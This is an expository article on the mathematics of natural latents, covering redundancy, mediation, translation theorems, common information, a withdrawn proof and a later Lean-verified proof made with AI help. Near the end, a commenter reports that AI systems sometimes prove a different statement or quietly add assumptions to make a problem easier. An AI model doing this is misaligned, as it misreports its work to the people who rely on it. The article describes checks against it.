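A natural latent is both a mediator and a redund, so Theorem 1 applies to it in two ways. It is a function of every mediator over the same observables, which makes it the least informative mediator. It also determines every redund, which makes it the most informative redund. In the shoe example, a full description of the left shoe (a mediator) determines the size (the natural latent), and the size determines whether the size is above 39 (a redund).

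If Λ and Λ' are both natural latents over the same observables, each determines the other by Theorem 1. They can differ only in their labels, as when Alice records shoe sizes in European numbers and Bob in British ones. In the approximate case, the uncertainty about Λ' given Λ is at most the mediation error of Λ plus the two redundancy errors of Λ', and the same holds with the two latents exchanged.

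Wentworth and Lorell suggest that agents who want to communicate could look for parts of the world that have natural latents and use words to refer to those latents. Uniqueness would then ensure that a translation exists. The agents would still have to find out which latent each word refers to, and which parts of the world that latent is defined over.

The blog post *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* relates the corollaries to two older quantities. In 1973 Peter Gács and János Körner measured what two variables have in common by the entropy of their largest exact redund. In 1975 Aaron Wyner used the smallest amount of information that an exact mediator can contain about the observables. Mutual information always lies between the two:

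largest redund ≤ I(X1;X2) ≤ cheapest mediator

All three quantities are 2 bits for the shoes, but they differ for Alice and Bob's spreadsheet of coin flips. Every combination of heads and tails occurs in the spreadsheet, so the only exact redunds are constants and the Gács–Körner quantity is zero. The mutual information between the flips is 0.046 bits. Wyner's quantity is 0.33 bits, and the mediator that attains it is Alice's latent, the kind of coin.

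So Alice already had the smallest possible explanation of the flips, but her coin was still not a function of Bob's switch, which shows that a mediator can be small without being translatable. According to the post, the three quantities are equal if and only if an exact natural latent exists, which is a demanding condition.

Another post, *Maximum redund=Maximal redund, Minimum mediator=Minimal mediator, & Naturality=Shrinking regimes of tradeoffs*, makes a similar comparison using entropy as the measure of size. Comparing entropies is easier than checking that one latent is a function of every rival, so a search for natural latents would benefit if the two tests agreed. For exact redunds they do. Let Z be a redund with the greatest possible entropy and Y any other redund. Each observable determines both, so the pair (Z,Y) is also a redund, and its entropy cannot exceed that of Z:

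H(Z) ≥ H(Z,Y) = H(Z) + H(Y|Z)

Hence H(Y|Z) = 0, so Z determines Y. This argument doesn't work for mediators, because combining two mediators makes a larger latent, not a smaller one. The post assumes that some mediator is a function of all the others, and proves under that assumption that a mediator with the least entropy is too.

### Why only natural latents give the guarantee

Theorem 2 shows that, in the setting above, Alice is guaranteed a translation if and only if her latent ΛA is a natural latent. The guarantee means that ΛA is a function of ΛB for every latent ΛB that Bob could use.

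One direction follows directly from Theorem 1. If ΛA is natural, it is a redund. Since Bob's latent is a mediator by assumption, Bob's latent then determines ΛA.

For the other direction, suppose Alice has the guarantee, which covers every mediator Bob might choose. X1 is always a mediator, as the first flip was when Bob used it as his switch, and so is X2. Bob may therefore choose ΛB = X1 or ΛB = X2, so the guarantee implies both H(ΛA|X1) = 0 and H(ΛA|X2) = 0, which together are the redundancy condition. Alice's latent satisfies mediation by assumption, so it is natural.

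For the coin and the switch, H(ΛA|ΛB) was 0.81 bits because Alice's coin has that redundancy error when each observable is a single flip.

In the approximate case, the two directions match to within a factor of two. If Alice's latent has at most ε bits of uncertainty given any exact mediator, then each of its redundancy errors is at most ε. Conversely, if each redundancy error is at most ε, then her latent has at most 2ε bits of uncertainty given any exact mediator. If Bob's latent is only an approximate mediator, its mediation error adds to the 2ε bound.

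Alice can get a useful guarantee for her coin by choosing larger observables. Suppose each row of the spreadsheet now contains two batches of ten flips of the same coin, X1 and X2. Each batch leaves about 0.16 bits of uncertainty about the coin, so any mediator Bob uses leaves at most about a third of a bit. With thirty flips in each batch, the limit falls to about 0.013 bits. With single flips, the inequality gives a limit of 1.6 bits, which is useless because there was only one bit of uncertainty about the coin to begin with.

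Wentworth and Lorell recommend the same grouping for a die of unknown bias. They would treat 1,000 rolls as two observables of 500 rolls each, rather than as 1,000 observables, because their proven error bound grows with the number of observables.

Larger batches also restrict Bob, because his latent now has to make the two batches independent rather than just two flips. Alice's guarantee therefore covers fewer possible Bobs, although it still covers one who memorizes a batch.

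### What the guarantee covers

In the first half of Theorem 2, redundancy alone makes Alice's latent a function of Bob's, whether or not hers is a mediator. If she didn't need to explain the whole correlation, she could use any redund, including a constant or whether a shoe is larger than size 39. The theorem singles out natural latents because its setting also requires her latent to be a mediator, which ensures that the latent she can translate contains everything the two observables have in common.

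The guarantee is strong because Alice checks her latent once, in her own model, and the result covers every mediator, including those nobody has thought of. Wentworth and Lorell propose that scientists could use this to check whether a concept will survive a change of theory, as Newtonian gravity survives as a limiting case of general relativity. If the old theory is right about two parts of the world, and the new theory explains every interaction between them, then a natural latent of the old theory over those parts is a function of the new theory's latents.

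The function depends on Bob's latent, so no single function works for every latent he might use. If Bob describes the left shoe in full, the function ignores the scuff. If he writes the size in code, the function has to decode it. The theorem guarantees that such a function exists, but not that it is simple or quick to compute.

The theorem also treats everything in Bob's model as one variable. Instead of a latent for shoe size, he might have one for whether the size is even and another for whether it is above 39. Together they determine Alice's latent, although neither does alone. Bob's latent may also be a copy of the raw data, so the theorem does not imply that he has or uses anything like Alice's concept.

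The reverse is not guaranteed, since Bob's latent is a function of Alice's only if his is natural too. If his latent describes the left shoe in full and hers gives only the shoe size, hers leaves one bit of his unknown. If he also added the day's weather, ΛB would still be a mediator, but Alice could not recover the weather from any amount of information about shoes.

The one-way form can be useful by itself. A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's post imagines a person and an AI system that make the same predictions about some future observables. The AI system's latent is a mediator, and the quantity the person cares about is a redund. The AI system then updates on information about those observables. In principle, the person can work out the quantity from the AI system's latent without seeing the observables. The commenter cautions that people often care about things that ordinary sensor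 readings do not come close to determining.

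## When a natural latent exists

Both theorems apply only if Alice has a natural latent, and many distributions don't have one. The spreadsheet of coin flips has no exact natural latent, so neither Alice nor Bob could have chosen one.

### Blocks in the joint table

Suppose X1 and X2 each have finitely many values. We can write their joint probabilities as a table, with a row for each value of X1 and a column for each value of X2. If Λ is an exact natural latent, redundancy gives

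f1(X1) = f2(X2) with probability 1

If we label every row with its value of f1 and every column with its value of f2, any cell whose two labels differ must have probability zero. Sorting the rows and columns by label therefore puts all the probability into separate rectangular blocks, one for each value of Λ. Mediation requires X1 and X2 to be independent within each block, so the rows of a block are multiples of one another.

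The converse is also true. If a table consists of separate blocks and the observables are independent within each block, the block's label is a natural latent. Either observable reveals the block, and the two share no further information once the block is known. Wentworth and Lorell summarize the criterion as independence given the value of a deterministic constraint, where the constraint is the equation above.

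The smallest interesting example has two equal blocks:

| | X2 = 1 | X2 = 2 | X2 = 3 | X2 = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 = 1 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| X1 = 2 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| X1 = 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| X1 = 4 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

The latent Λ is whether the row belongs to the upper-left or the lower-right block, which is 1 bit. Each observable determines Λ, so H(Λ|X1) = H(Λ|X2) = 0. Within a block, all four cells are equally likely, so I(X1;X2|Λ) = 0.

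To test a larger table quickly, one can merge any rows that are multiples of one another and then do the same with the columns, as Wang, Ishwar and Rane (2014) do in *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives*. An exact natural latent exists if and only if each remaining row and column has a single nonzero cell. The table above shrinks to two rows and two columns with 1/2 in each diagonal cell, so it has an exact natural latent. The spreadsheet of coin flips has none, because it doesn't shrink and all four of its cells are nonzero.

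Wang and colleagues needed the test for a problem in cryptography. Two people want to generate a pair of correlated values, one each, without either learning more about the other's value than their own value reveals. With no help beyond talking to each other, they can do this only for tables that pass the test. They agree out loud on a block, which is the natural latent, and then each privately draws a value from within it.

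The criterion fails easily. In the shoe example, both shoes of a pair had the same size and the scuffs were independent. Real shoes are worn together, so suppose the two scuff records match nine times in ten. The size still matches exactly, but it no longer accounts for everything the shoes have in common, and its mediation error is 0.53 bits. No exact natural latent exists for these shoes. If Alice and Bob leave the scuffs out of the observables, the size is a natural latent again. Whether a natural latent exists therefore depends on the chosen observables, and a good concept can fail the test because the observables include another correlated feature.

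### Common information

For any exact redund Q, the information the observables share splits into two parts. Since X1 determines Q, adding Q to X1 changes nothing, and the chain rule gives

I(X1;X2) = I(X1,Q;X2) = I(Q;X2) + I(X1;X2|Q) = H(Q) + I(X1;X2|Q)

The last step uses the fact that X2 determines Q too. The Gács–Körner common information is the largest possible H(Q), which the block label attains when we divide the table into as many blocks as possible. The difference between the mutual information and the common information is then that label's mediation error, which is zero exactly when the label is a natural latent. For the worn shoes, the common information is 2 bits and the mutual information is 2.53 bits.

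Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran (2012), in *Assisted Common Information with an Application to Secure Two-Party Sampling*, call a pair of observables "perfectly resolvable" if it has an exact natural latent. The worn shoes do not have one. The paper also gives a matching formula for Wyner's quantity, the size of the smallest exact mediator. This size equals the mutual information plus the smallest total redundancy error an exact mediator can have, where redundancy is measured in the weaker way that allows a latent to contain noise.

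Gács and Körner's original result, in their 1973 paper *Common information is far less than mutual information*, concerns long sequences. One person sees the first column of a long spreadsheet and another sees the second. Each computes a string from what they see, and the two strings must almost always agree. Gács and Körner proved that, per row, these people can extract no more than the entropy of the block label, however long the spreadsheet is. The table for Alice and Bob's spreadsheet is a single block, so they can extract zero bits per row. Batches of ten flips succeeded in the previous section because those flips all came from one coin. Each row of the original spreadsheet has its own coin, so a longer spreadsheet adds new coins as fast as it adds evidence.

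The proof in Csirmaz (2023), *A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem*, gives a further result about approximate latents. For any two variables U and V defined alongside the observables, every latent has a total error of at least

I(X1;X2) − I(X1;X2|U) − I(X1;X2|V) − I(U;V)

Csirmaz shows how to choose U and V so that this is positive whenever a table fails the block criterion. A fixed finite table therefore either has an exact natural latent or has a positive minimum error, though that minimum may be small enough to ignore.

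### A bit and its noisy copy

Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran modify the two-block table above by moving a little probability outside the blocks, so that each cell inside a block has probability (1−q)/8 and each cell outside has probability q/8. However small q is, the table is now a single block. The common information drops from 1 bit to zero, although the observables' mutual information is still almost 1 bit when q is small. As *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (2015) puts it, two variables can be "highly correlated and yet have nothing explicitly in common".

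The positions within the blocks play no part in this, so we can drop them. What remains is a fair bit X1 and a copy X2 that is flipped with probability q. (The spreadsheet of coin flips is the case q = 3/8.) A constant latent has no redundancy error, and its mediation error is everything the two bits share, 1 − h(q). If the latent is X1 itself, the mediation error is zero and so is H(Λ|X1), but H(Λ|X2) is h(q). In bits:

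| q | Total error, constant latent | Total error, Λ = X1 | Largest exact redund | Cheapest exact mediator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.919 | 0.081 | 0 | 0.990 |
| 0.1 | 0.531 | 0.469 | 0 | 0.873 |
| 3/8 | 0.046 | 0.954 | 0 | 0.332 |

The four values of the two bits can be grouped in only fifteen ways, so we can check every latent that is a function of the bits. At q = 0.01 and q = 0.1, X1 and X2 tie for the smallest total error. The next best latent at q = 0.1 is whether both bits are 1, with a total error of 0.476 bits. When q is above about 0.11, a constant has a smaller total error than X1.

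At q = 0.01, Theorem 1 guarantees that someone who knows Bob's latent can guess Alice's bit with an error rate of at most about 4%. At q = 0.1, the bound is 23%, compared with 50% for guessing with no information. The best latent at q = 0.1 is a poor natural latent, even though most scientists would consider a copy that is right 90% of the time to be strongly correlated with the original.

If no combination of values has probability zero, the whole table is one block, and an exact natural latent exists only if X1 and X2 are independent. The latent is then a constant. An agent that allows even a one-in-a-billion chance of misreading a thermometer has a table of this kind, so the exact theorem is almost never applicable to real agents, and the approximate version is needed instead.

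Fortunately, the errors themselves change smoothly. Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran prove that if two joint tables differ by a total variation distance of ε (half the sum of the differences between their cells), then moving a latent from one to the other raises each error by at most

2h(ε) + ε log₂ m

where m is the larger number of values that either observable has. They too measure redundancy in the weaker way. With a leak of q = 0.01 in the four-by-four table, the bound is 0.18 bits for each error. The best latent does better than that, with 0.081 bits in total. By contrast, the common information jumps from 1 bit to zero as soon as there is any leak, so it's a bad guide to whether an approximate natural latent exists.

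### The gas, the die and the slow variable

Wentworth and Lorell give three examples of approximate natural latents in the 2025 paper and say that these contain "no formalism". The paper's only calculation, for Carol's coin, concerns a redund that isn't a natural latent.

The first example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, where the observables are the detailed states of separate chunks. The argument for redundancy is that any chunk of reasonable size gives a precise estimate of the temperature. The argument for mediation is that chaos should make chunks that are not too close together nearly independent once the temperature is known. Neither error is computed. The mediation argument also applies only to observers who can't follow the molecules. If the gas started out colder on one side of the room, its present state is one of the relatively few that could have evolved from that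 start. Someone with unlimited computing power could use this to infer something about one chunk from another, even after knowing the temperature.

In the second example, the observables are rolls of a die of unknown bias. Mediation is exact because the model assumes that the rolls are independent given the bias. The argument for redundancy is that different large sets of rolls give nearly the same estimate of the bias. This does not yet give the redundancy error in bits, and if the bias can take any value in a range, H(Λ|X1) is infinite.

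Replacing the bias with something we can compute, such as the overall frequency of each outcome, makes the batches more dependent. Suppose Carol records the total number of heads in her two batches of 1,000 flips. The batches shared about 3.9 bits of information before she recorded the total. Given the total, they share about 5.1 bits, because the number of heads in the first batch now fixes the number in the second. The total is an excellent estimate of the bias, but its last few digits create a dependence that wasn't there before.

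The third example is a Markov chain, a process in which each state depends only on the one before. If one component of the state almost certainly stays the same over T steps while the rest is thoroughly scrambled, that component should be an approximate natural latent between the first state and the last. Both conditions are nearly assumed here, since the unchanged component gives redundancy and the scrambling of the rest gives mediation.

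A small chain shows what the assumptions amount to. It has four states in two pairs. At each step it switches to the other pair with probability 1/10,000, and then picks one of the two states in its current pair at random. If we start it in a random state, the joint table for the first and last states is exactly the leaky table above, with

q = (1 − 0.9998ᵀ)/2

After 100 steps, q is about 0.01, so the starting pair is a good natural latent with a total error of 0.08 bits. After 10,000 steps, its error is 0.99 bits. By then the first and last states are almost independent, and a constant latent has an error of only 0.013 bits. The hardest case is in between, at about 1,240 steps, when the starting pair and the constant each have an error of half a bit. A slow variable is therefore a natural latent only over periods much shorter than the time it takes to change.

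### Strong and weak redundancy

With more than two observables, redundancy can be strong or weak. Under strong redundancy, any single observable gives all the information about the latent that the whole set gives. Under weak redundancy, the set still gives all that information when any one observable is left out. The temperature of a bucket of water is strongly redundant because a thermometer in any part of the water measures it. The bias of a die is only weakly redundant because one roll reveals little about it, but 999 rolls reveal almost as much as 1,000.

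The difference can be large. Suppose X1 to X24 are 24 readings of a quantity θ, which follows a standard normal distribution, and each reading adds independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1/2. Since θ is continuous, we measure the error as the information about θ that the missing readings would add:

| What we have | Information the other readings would add |
|---|---|
| 23 readings | 0.03 bits |
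| 12 readings | 0.49 bits |
| 8 readings | 0.78 bits |
| 1 reading | 2.14 bits |

Weak redundancy is much easier to satisfy, but it supports weaker conclusions. With many observables, the proof adds up a separate error for each one. Grouping them into two batches, as with the 1,000 die rolls earlier, avoids this and makes each redundancy error smaller, because a batch determines the latent better than a single reading. In this example, two batches of twelve reduce the strong redundancy error from 2.14 bits to 0.49. Three batches of eight are a little worse, since each has less data. More readings would not help much, because the error for two equal batches stays close to half a bit at any batch size.

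Grouping requires a latent that each group determines by itself, and weak redundancy does not ensure this. Let X1 and X2 be independent fair bits, and let X3 be 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Any two of the bits determine the third, so the full list of three bits is a weakly redundant latent with no error. But if we divide the bits into two groups, one group contains a single bit, which leaves 1 bit of the latent unknown.

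### Searching by resampling

So far somebody has had to propose a latent and then check it. Wentworth and Lorell also devised a way to construct a candidate directly from the joint distribution of the observables. It is related to the resampling described earlier, in which we redraw one variable at a time over and over, but here we redraw every variable once, and all at the same time. Each new value X'i comes from the distribution of Xi given the original values of all the other observables:

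P(x'|x) = Πi P(Xi = x'i | Xj = xj for all j ≠ i)

The latent is the full list of new values, X'. In the two-block table, redrawing X1 given X2 keeps the block and picks a new position inside it at random, and redrawing X2 does the same. X' therefore contains information about the block but not about the original positions within it. In general, if a natural latent exists, each observable consists of that latent plus its own noise, and the redraw keeps the latent and replaces the noise.

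Wentworth and Lorell proved two results about X'. The first is that its strong redundancy error is an upper limit on its mediation error, so only redundancy needs checking. The second compares X' with every possible rival. If some latent over three or more observables has a mediation error of ε_med and strong redundancy errors of ε_red, then the strong redundancy error of X' is at most

9 ε_med + 7 ε_red

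The proof doesn't cover two observables, which is why grouping into three batches is sometimes preferable to two.

If X' has small errors, it is itself an approximate natural latent. If its errors are large, then by these results no latent can have very small errors. Wentworth and Lorell applied this test to the 24 readings. X' had a mediation error of 0.001 bits and a strong redundancy error of 2.131 bits, close to θ's 0 and 2.139 bits. Any other latent must therefore satisfy 9 ε_med + 7 ε_red ≥ 2.13, so an exact mediator must have a redundancy error of at least 0.30 bits. The test leaves open whether some latent has an error between 0.30 bits and the 2.14 bits of θ.

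The construction also requires the distribution of each observable given all the others. For normal distributions this is a matter of linear algebra, but for a realistic system it may be far out of reach. The blog post *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* proposes a target that may be easier to optimize. For two observables and a latent that is a function of them, its formulas give

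total error = I(X1;X2) + 3H(Λ) − 2[ I(X1;Λ) + I(X2;Λ) ]

Among latents with the same entropy, the one that shares the most information with the individual observables has the smallest mediation error and the smallest total redundancy error. One can therefore search by fixing an entropy, maximizing the sum in brackets, and repeating for other entropies. A higher entropy generally lowers the mediation error and raises the redundancy errors. In the two-block table, the block has an entropy of 1 bit and shares 1 bit with each observable, so the total is 1 + 3 − 4 = 0.

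Both methods require the observables to be chosen beforehand. For the worn shoes, whose scuffs are correlated, either method could show that the best latent is poor, but neither would show that the scuffs should be left out.

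## Stochastic and deterministic natural latents: a withdrawn proof and a machine-checked one

The translation theorems require each observable to nearly determine Alice's latent. Some of Wentworth and Lorell's standard examples, such as the bias of a coin, satisfy only a weaker redundancy condition that lets a latent contain independent noise. From April 2025 to August 2026, it was an open question whether a comparably good latent of the stronger kind exists whenever a good one of the weaker kind does. A computer-checked proof has since shown that it does, but with an error bound too loose to be useful for the coin.

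### Two ways to measure redundancy

Both kinds of natural latent have the same mediation error, I(X1;X2|Λ). They differ in their redundancy errors:

| | Error for X1 | Error for X2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic natural latent | I(Λ;X2\|X1) | I(Λ;X1\|X2) |
| Deterministic natural latent | H(Λ\|X1) | H(Λ\|X2) |

The stochastic error for X1 is what X2 would add to someone's knowledge of the latent after seeing X1. The deterministic error is everything that person still doesn't know about the latent. The chain rule connects the two:

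H(Λ|X1) = I(Λ;X2|X1) + H(Λ|X1,X2)

The last term is the uncertainty about the latent that remains given both observables. It is never negative, so every deterministic natural latent is also a stochastic one, with errors no larger.

The converse fails when a latent contains noise. In the shoe example, suppose Alice flips a coin for each pair, and her latent is the size together with the result of the flip. The two shoes are still independent given this latent. Once she has seen the left shoe, she learns nothing more about the latent from the right shoe, and vice versa, because the coin is independent of both shoes. All three stochastic errors are therefore zero. But H(Λ|X1) and H(Λ|X2) are now 1 bit each, and if she flips ten coins they are 10 bits each.

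Carol's coin has this kind of noise without anyone adding it. Suppose her latent is the coin's bias to six decimal places, which has an entropy of about 20 bits. A batch of 1,000 flips gives her about 4.4 bits of information about the bias, so the deterministic error for each batch is the remaining 15.6 bits or so. The stochastic error is only about 0.5 bits, because a second batch of the same length halves the variance of her estimate, which removes ½ log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits of uncertainty. The later decimal places are noise, since neither batch comes close to revealing them.

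Each of the three errors in the stochastic conditions measures how far one of the variables X1, X2 and Λ is from making the other two independent. A researcher with a large dataset can therefore look for triples in which every variable mediates between the other two, without first deciding which one is the latent.

### What each kind guarantees

If Alice's latent is a deterministic natural latent, Theorem 1 limits H(ΛA|ΛB), so someone who knows Bob's latent can nearly work out hers. No such limit is possible for the size-and-coin latent, because Bob cannot know how her coin landed.

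In the March 2025 draft of their paper, Wentworth and Lorell aimed for a weaker guarantee, that Alice's latent is independent of the observables given Bob's. Once we know Bob's latent, hers then has nothing more to tell us about the observables. We can derive an approximate version in much the same way as Theorem 1. If the two latents are connected only through the observables, then

I(ΛA;X1,X2|ΛB) ≤ I(X1;X2|ΛB) + I(ΛA;X2|X1) + I(ΛA;X1|X2)

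To see this, we can split the left side into the sum of I(ΛA;X1|ΛB) and I(ΛA;X2|X1,ΛB). As in the earlier proof, the first part is at most I(X1;X2|ΛB) + I(ΛA;X1|X2,ΛB). ΛA and ΛB are independent given the observables, so the extra conditioning on ΛB in I(ΛA;X1|X2,ΛB) and I(ΛA;X2|X1,ΛB) cannot raise either term above the corresponding stochastic error.

This guarantee needs the assumption about how the latents are connected, though the deterministic one doesn't. Suppose Bob's latent is the shoe size together with whether Alice's coin "matches" the left shoe, where heads matches a scuffed shoe and tails an unscuffed one. His latent is still a mediator, but someone who knows it and then learns how Alice's coin landed can work out whether the left shoe is scuffed.

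*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, an earlier blog post, lists uniqueness as the property the stronger, deterministic definition adds. Two stochastic natural latents over the same observables agree only in what they reveal about those observables, and can differ by any amount of private noise.

### The exact case

If a stochastic natural latent has no error at all, a deterministic one always exists. Both redundancy errors are zero, so for every combination of x1 and x2 that can occur,

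P(λ|x1) = P(λ|x1,x2) = P(λ|x2)

Let Q be this whole distribution, which describes what someone who has seen the observables believes about Λ. X1 and X2 each determine Q on their own, so Q is a redund even if Λ is very noisy.

We still have to show that Q is a mediator. Since Λ is a mediator and Q is a redund, Theorem 1 implies that each value λ goes with a single value q. And once we know q, learning λ tells us nothing more about the observables, because q already contains everything that connects them to Λ. Therefore

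P(x1,x2|q) = P(x1,x2|λ)

X1 and X2 are independent given λ, so they are independent given q too. Q is therefore an exact deterministic natural latent, and its values label the blocks of the joint table.

For Alice's size-and-coin latent, a size-40 shoe leads to the belief "size 40, with heads and tails equally likely". Each size leads to a different belief, so Q is just the size, without the coin.

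In the approximate case, P(λ|x1) and P(λ|x2) are usually close but not identical. If Carol gets 503 heads in one batch and 498 in the other, the batches give her slightly different beliefs about the bias. A proof has to treat such beliefs as the same without merging so many that the latent no longer explains the correlation.

### The bounty and the first proof

On 21 April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that a stochastic natural latent with small errors implies a deterministic one with comparable errors. They said the errors could grow by a factor of two or three. Several readers tried cutting off the less informative digits of the latent, but could not find a general rule for where to cut. Two weeks later, *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem* offered a second prize for a related question, whether there is always an approximately deterministic redund that determines all the others.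 A solution with good enough bounds would have won both prizes.

Wentworth and Lorell then announced their own proof on 22 August, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. (The symbol ∃ means "there exists".) They claimed that if each stochastic error is at most ε, some latent has deterministic errors of at most 9ε. A reader illustrated the result with a room's temperature, which affects both whether a mirror fogs up and whether a person gets goose pimples. Neither sign reveals the exact temperature. But if both appear at about the same temperature, each reveals whether the room is colder than that, and this yes-or-no fact is the deterministic latent.

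The proof had three steps:

1. Redraw the latent using X2 alone. Someone looks at X2, discards the old value of Λ, and draws a new one from P(Λ|X2). The new latent Λ' depends on the observables only through X2, so I(Λ';X1|X2) is exactly zero. The other two errors were supposed to stay small.
2. Improve this latent until no error can fall without another rising.
3. Merge some of its values. If two values of the improved latent can both occur with the same x2, they turn out to give identical predictions about X1. Merging them makes no error worse, and once all such values have merged, the latent is a function of X2.

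The first step relied on a lemma from Wentworth and Lorell's earlier post, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. They claimed that if both stochastic redundancy errors are small before the redraw, both are small afterwards, up to a fixed multiple.

### The flaw

In October, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood reported that the lemma is false. They had planned to try for the bounty, but Wentworth and Lorell's proof appeared first, so they decided to study it and improve the constant. They found the flaw after about 20 hours of work and spent several more days checking it.

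A small example shows how the lemma fails. Let X1 be whether a building is on fire and X2 whether its alarm sounds. The alarm always sounds in a fire, and false alarms are as common as fires:

| | No alarm | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| No fire | 1 − 2w | w |
| Fire | 0 | w |

If the latent is a copy of X1, the variable for whether there is a fire, its only error is the uncertainty about the fire that remains after an alarm. Alarms have probability 2w and leave 1 bit of uncertainty, so the error is 2w bits.

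Now redraw the latent from X2. If the alarm is silent, Λ' is "no fire". If it sounds, Λ' is "fire" or "no fire" with equal probability. Consider someone who can see that there is no fire. Before hearing anything about the alarm, this person gives Λ' = "fire" a probability of about w/2. If the alarm then turns out to be sounding, the probability jumps to 1/2. The new redundancy error, I(Λ';X2|X1), is the average information gained in this way:

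| w | Error before the redraw | Error after the redraw | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.02 bits | 0.035 bits | 1.8 |
| 1 in a million | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ bits | 1.02 × 10⁻⁵ bits | 5.1 |
| 1 in a trillion | 2.0 × 10⁻¹² bits | 2.02 × 10⁻¹¹ bits | 10.1 |

The ratio is approximately ¼ log₂(1/w) + 0.11, so it grows without limit as fires become rarer. Redrawing from X1 instead would avoid the problem in this example. But redrawing from either observable fails if we add a second, independent table of the same kind with the observables' roles exchanged, include half of it in each observable, and include the corresponding copy in the latent.

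Gillen and Harwood's own counterexample also put nearly all the probability on one outcome, and its ratio was above 10. Lorell then helped them strengthen it until the ratio had no upper limit. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases in their tests but had taken them for rounding errors.

After shrinking most of the probabilities in two distributions toward zero, the original proof mistakenly approximated the KL divergence between them with a squared distance, which is much easier to handle. The approximation is accurate when the ratio of the two probabilities for each outcome is close to 1. Shrinking both probabilities by the same factor reduces their difference but leaves that ratio unchanged. For the false alarm, the probabilities are 1/2 and about w/2, so one stays about 1/w times the other however much we shrink them.

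Wentworth and Lorell soon thought it more than 80% likely that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory. They proved a related result that averages the error over the original distribution, but the lemma needed an average over the new distribution, where the troublesome combination is more common. In the fire example, the latent is never "fire" during a false alarm before the redraw, but afterwards it is "fire" in half of all false alarms.

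At the end of October, Lorell proved a version of the lemma for another measure of error, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This measure compares each of two distributions with their average and takes the mean of the results. It never exceeds 1 bit, so a false alarm of probability w adds an error of at most about w, however surprising it is. With this measure, each error after the redraw is at most five times the sum of the original errors. But the translation theorems measure error with entropies and KL divergences, so Lorell's result did not restore the withdrawn proof.

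### Why the translation theorems survived

Wentworth and Lorell published their translation paper on 4 September 2025, while they still believed the August proof, which was later withdrawn. They had announced that, because of that proof, they would largely abandon stochastic natural latents and rewrite an earlier version of the paper with deterministic ones.

It plays no part in the proofs. Theorem 1 takes the deterministic redundancy errors as given, and its proof never redraws a latent. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* had already derived the same properties this way, and noted that assuming determinism from the start makes the proofs shorter and the bounds better.

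Without the withdrawn proof, someone who found a stochastic natural latent in a dataset could no longer conclude that the dataset also had a deterministic one. They therefore could not be sure that Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorems applied to anything in it.

### Numerical evidence for the conjecture

After finding the flaw, Gillen and Harwood tried another way to prove the conjecture and described their results in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026). They add the mediation and redundancy errors and compare the lowest total for a stochastic latent with the lowest total for a deterministic one.

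Three deterministic latents are available for any joint table. A constant has a total error of I(X1;X2), a copy of X1 has H(X1|X2), and a copy of X2 has H(X2|X1). The lowest total error of any deterministic latent is therefore at most the smallest of these three. For pairs of bits, Gillen and Harwood often found it very close to this upper bound.

Adding randomness to a latent can reduce its total error below that of any deterministic latent. In the earlier example of a fair bit and a copy that is wrong with probability q, now with q = 0.11, a constant latent and a latent that copies either bit each have a total error of about 0.50 bits, and no other function of the two bits does better. A stochastic latent can instead be a fair coin flip when the bits disagree and, when they agree, equal their common value 95% of the time and the opposite value 5% of the time. Its mediation error is 0.070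 bits and its stochastic redundancy errors are 0.103 bits each, for a total of 0.275 bits.

The ratio between these totals, 1.82, is the largest that Gillen and Harwood found. They came close to proving that it is the maximum for pairs of fair bits, but they showed only that small changes can't improve their best stochastic latent. For observables with three values each, their searches gave ratios of about 1.79. Larger tables are harder to search because the optimizer gets stuck in local optima.

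The planned last step of the proof was to show that no stochastic latent can have a total error much smaller than that of the best constant or copy. A commenter pointed out that this is impossible. Let X1 and X2 be strings of 2k random bits that share their first k bits and are otherwise independent. The shared bits are a natural latent with zero error, while the constant and the copies each have an error of k bits. Any proof of the conjecture would have to handle distributions like this, in which the right latent is neither a constant nor a copy.

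By January 2026 Gillen and Harwood had no good leads on a general proof. They suggested that an automated theorem prover might find one within a year or two.

### The machine-checked theorem

Seven months later, on 11 August 2026, Lorell announced a proof that he had obtained after about a month of work with large language models in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every step of a Lean proof, so readers don't have to trust the person or model that wrote it. Lorell did not publish a version in ordinary prose, because he considered the proof too ugly to present.

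The theorem holds for observables with any finite number of values. There is a constant C such that, for every joint distribution of X1 and X2, some function F = f(X1,X2) satisfies

I(X1;X2|F) + H(F|X1) + H(F|X2) ≤ C × [ I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ;X2|X1) + I(Λ;X1|X2) ]

for every latent Λ. The left side is the total deterministic error of F, and the bracket is the total stochastic error of Λ. A single F works for all latents at once.

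The same C must work for every table, however large. Otherwise the conjecture would be trivial, because the errors could grow with the table, and some deterministic latent always exists if we allow large enough errors.

Lorell's first value for C was 1,771. Other people, most of them using AI systems, lowered it to 698 and then to 96. A Lean proof posted by a contributor shows that C must be at least about 1.948, so 1.82 is not the worst possible ratio. Lorell expects the true value to be between 2 and 5. He would like a proof that comes close to it, partly because such a proof is more likely to reveal why the theorem is true. He would also like a constructive proof, one that shows how to find F.

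A Lean proof can still mislead if the formal statement differs from the intended one. One commenter warned that AI systems sometimes prove something else, and another had seen them add assumptions to make a problem easier. This theorem has had an unusually good check. Before Lorell's announcement, someone else had formalized the same conjecture without using AI, and with a little extra code connecting the two versions, Lorell's files proved that one too. The same person also ran the solution through a checker designed to resist deliberate tricks, so that the result didn't depend on trusting any AI output.

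This check covered the theorem as first announced. Another commenter posted a report by the AI model Claude Opus 5, which had rebuilt the proof for 698 from a clean copy and found that it passed. The value 96 and the lower bound came later and have had less independent checking.

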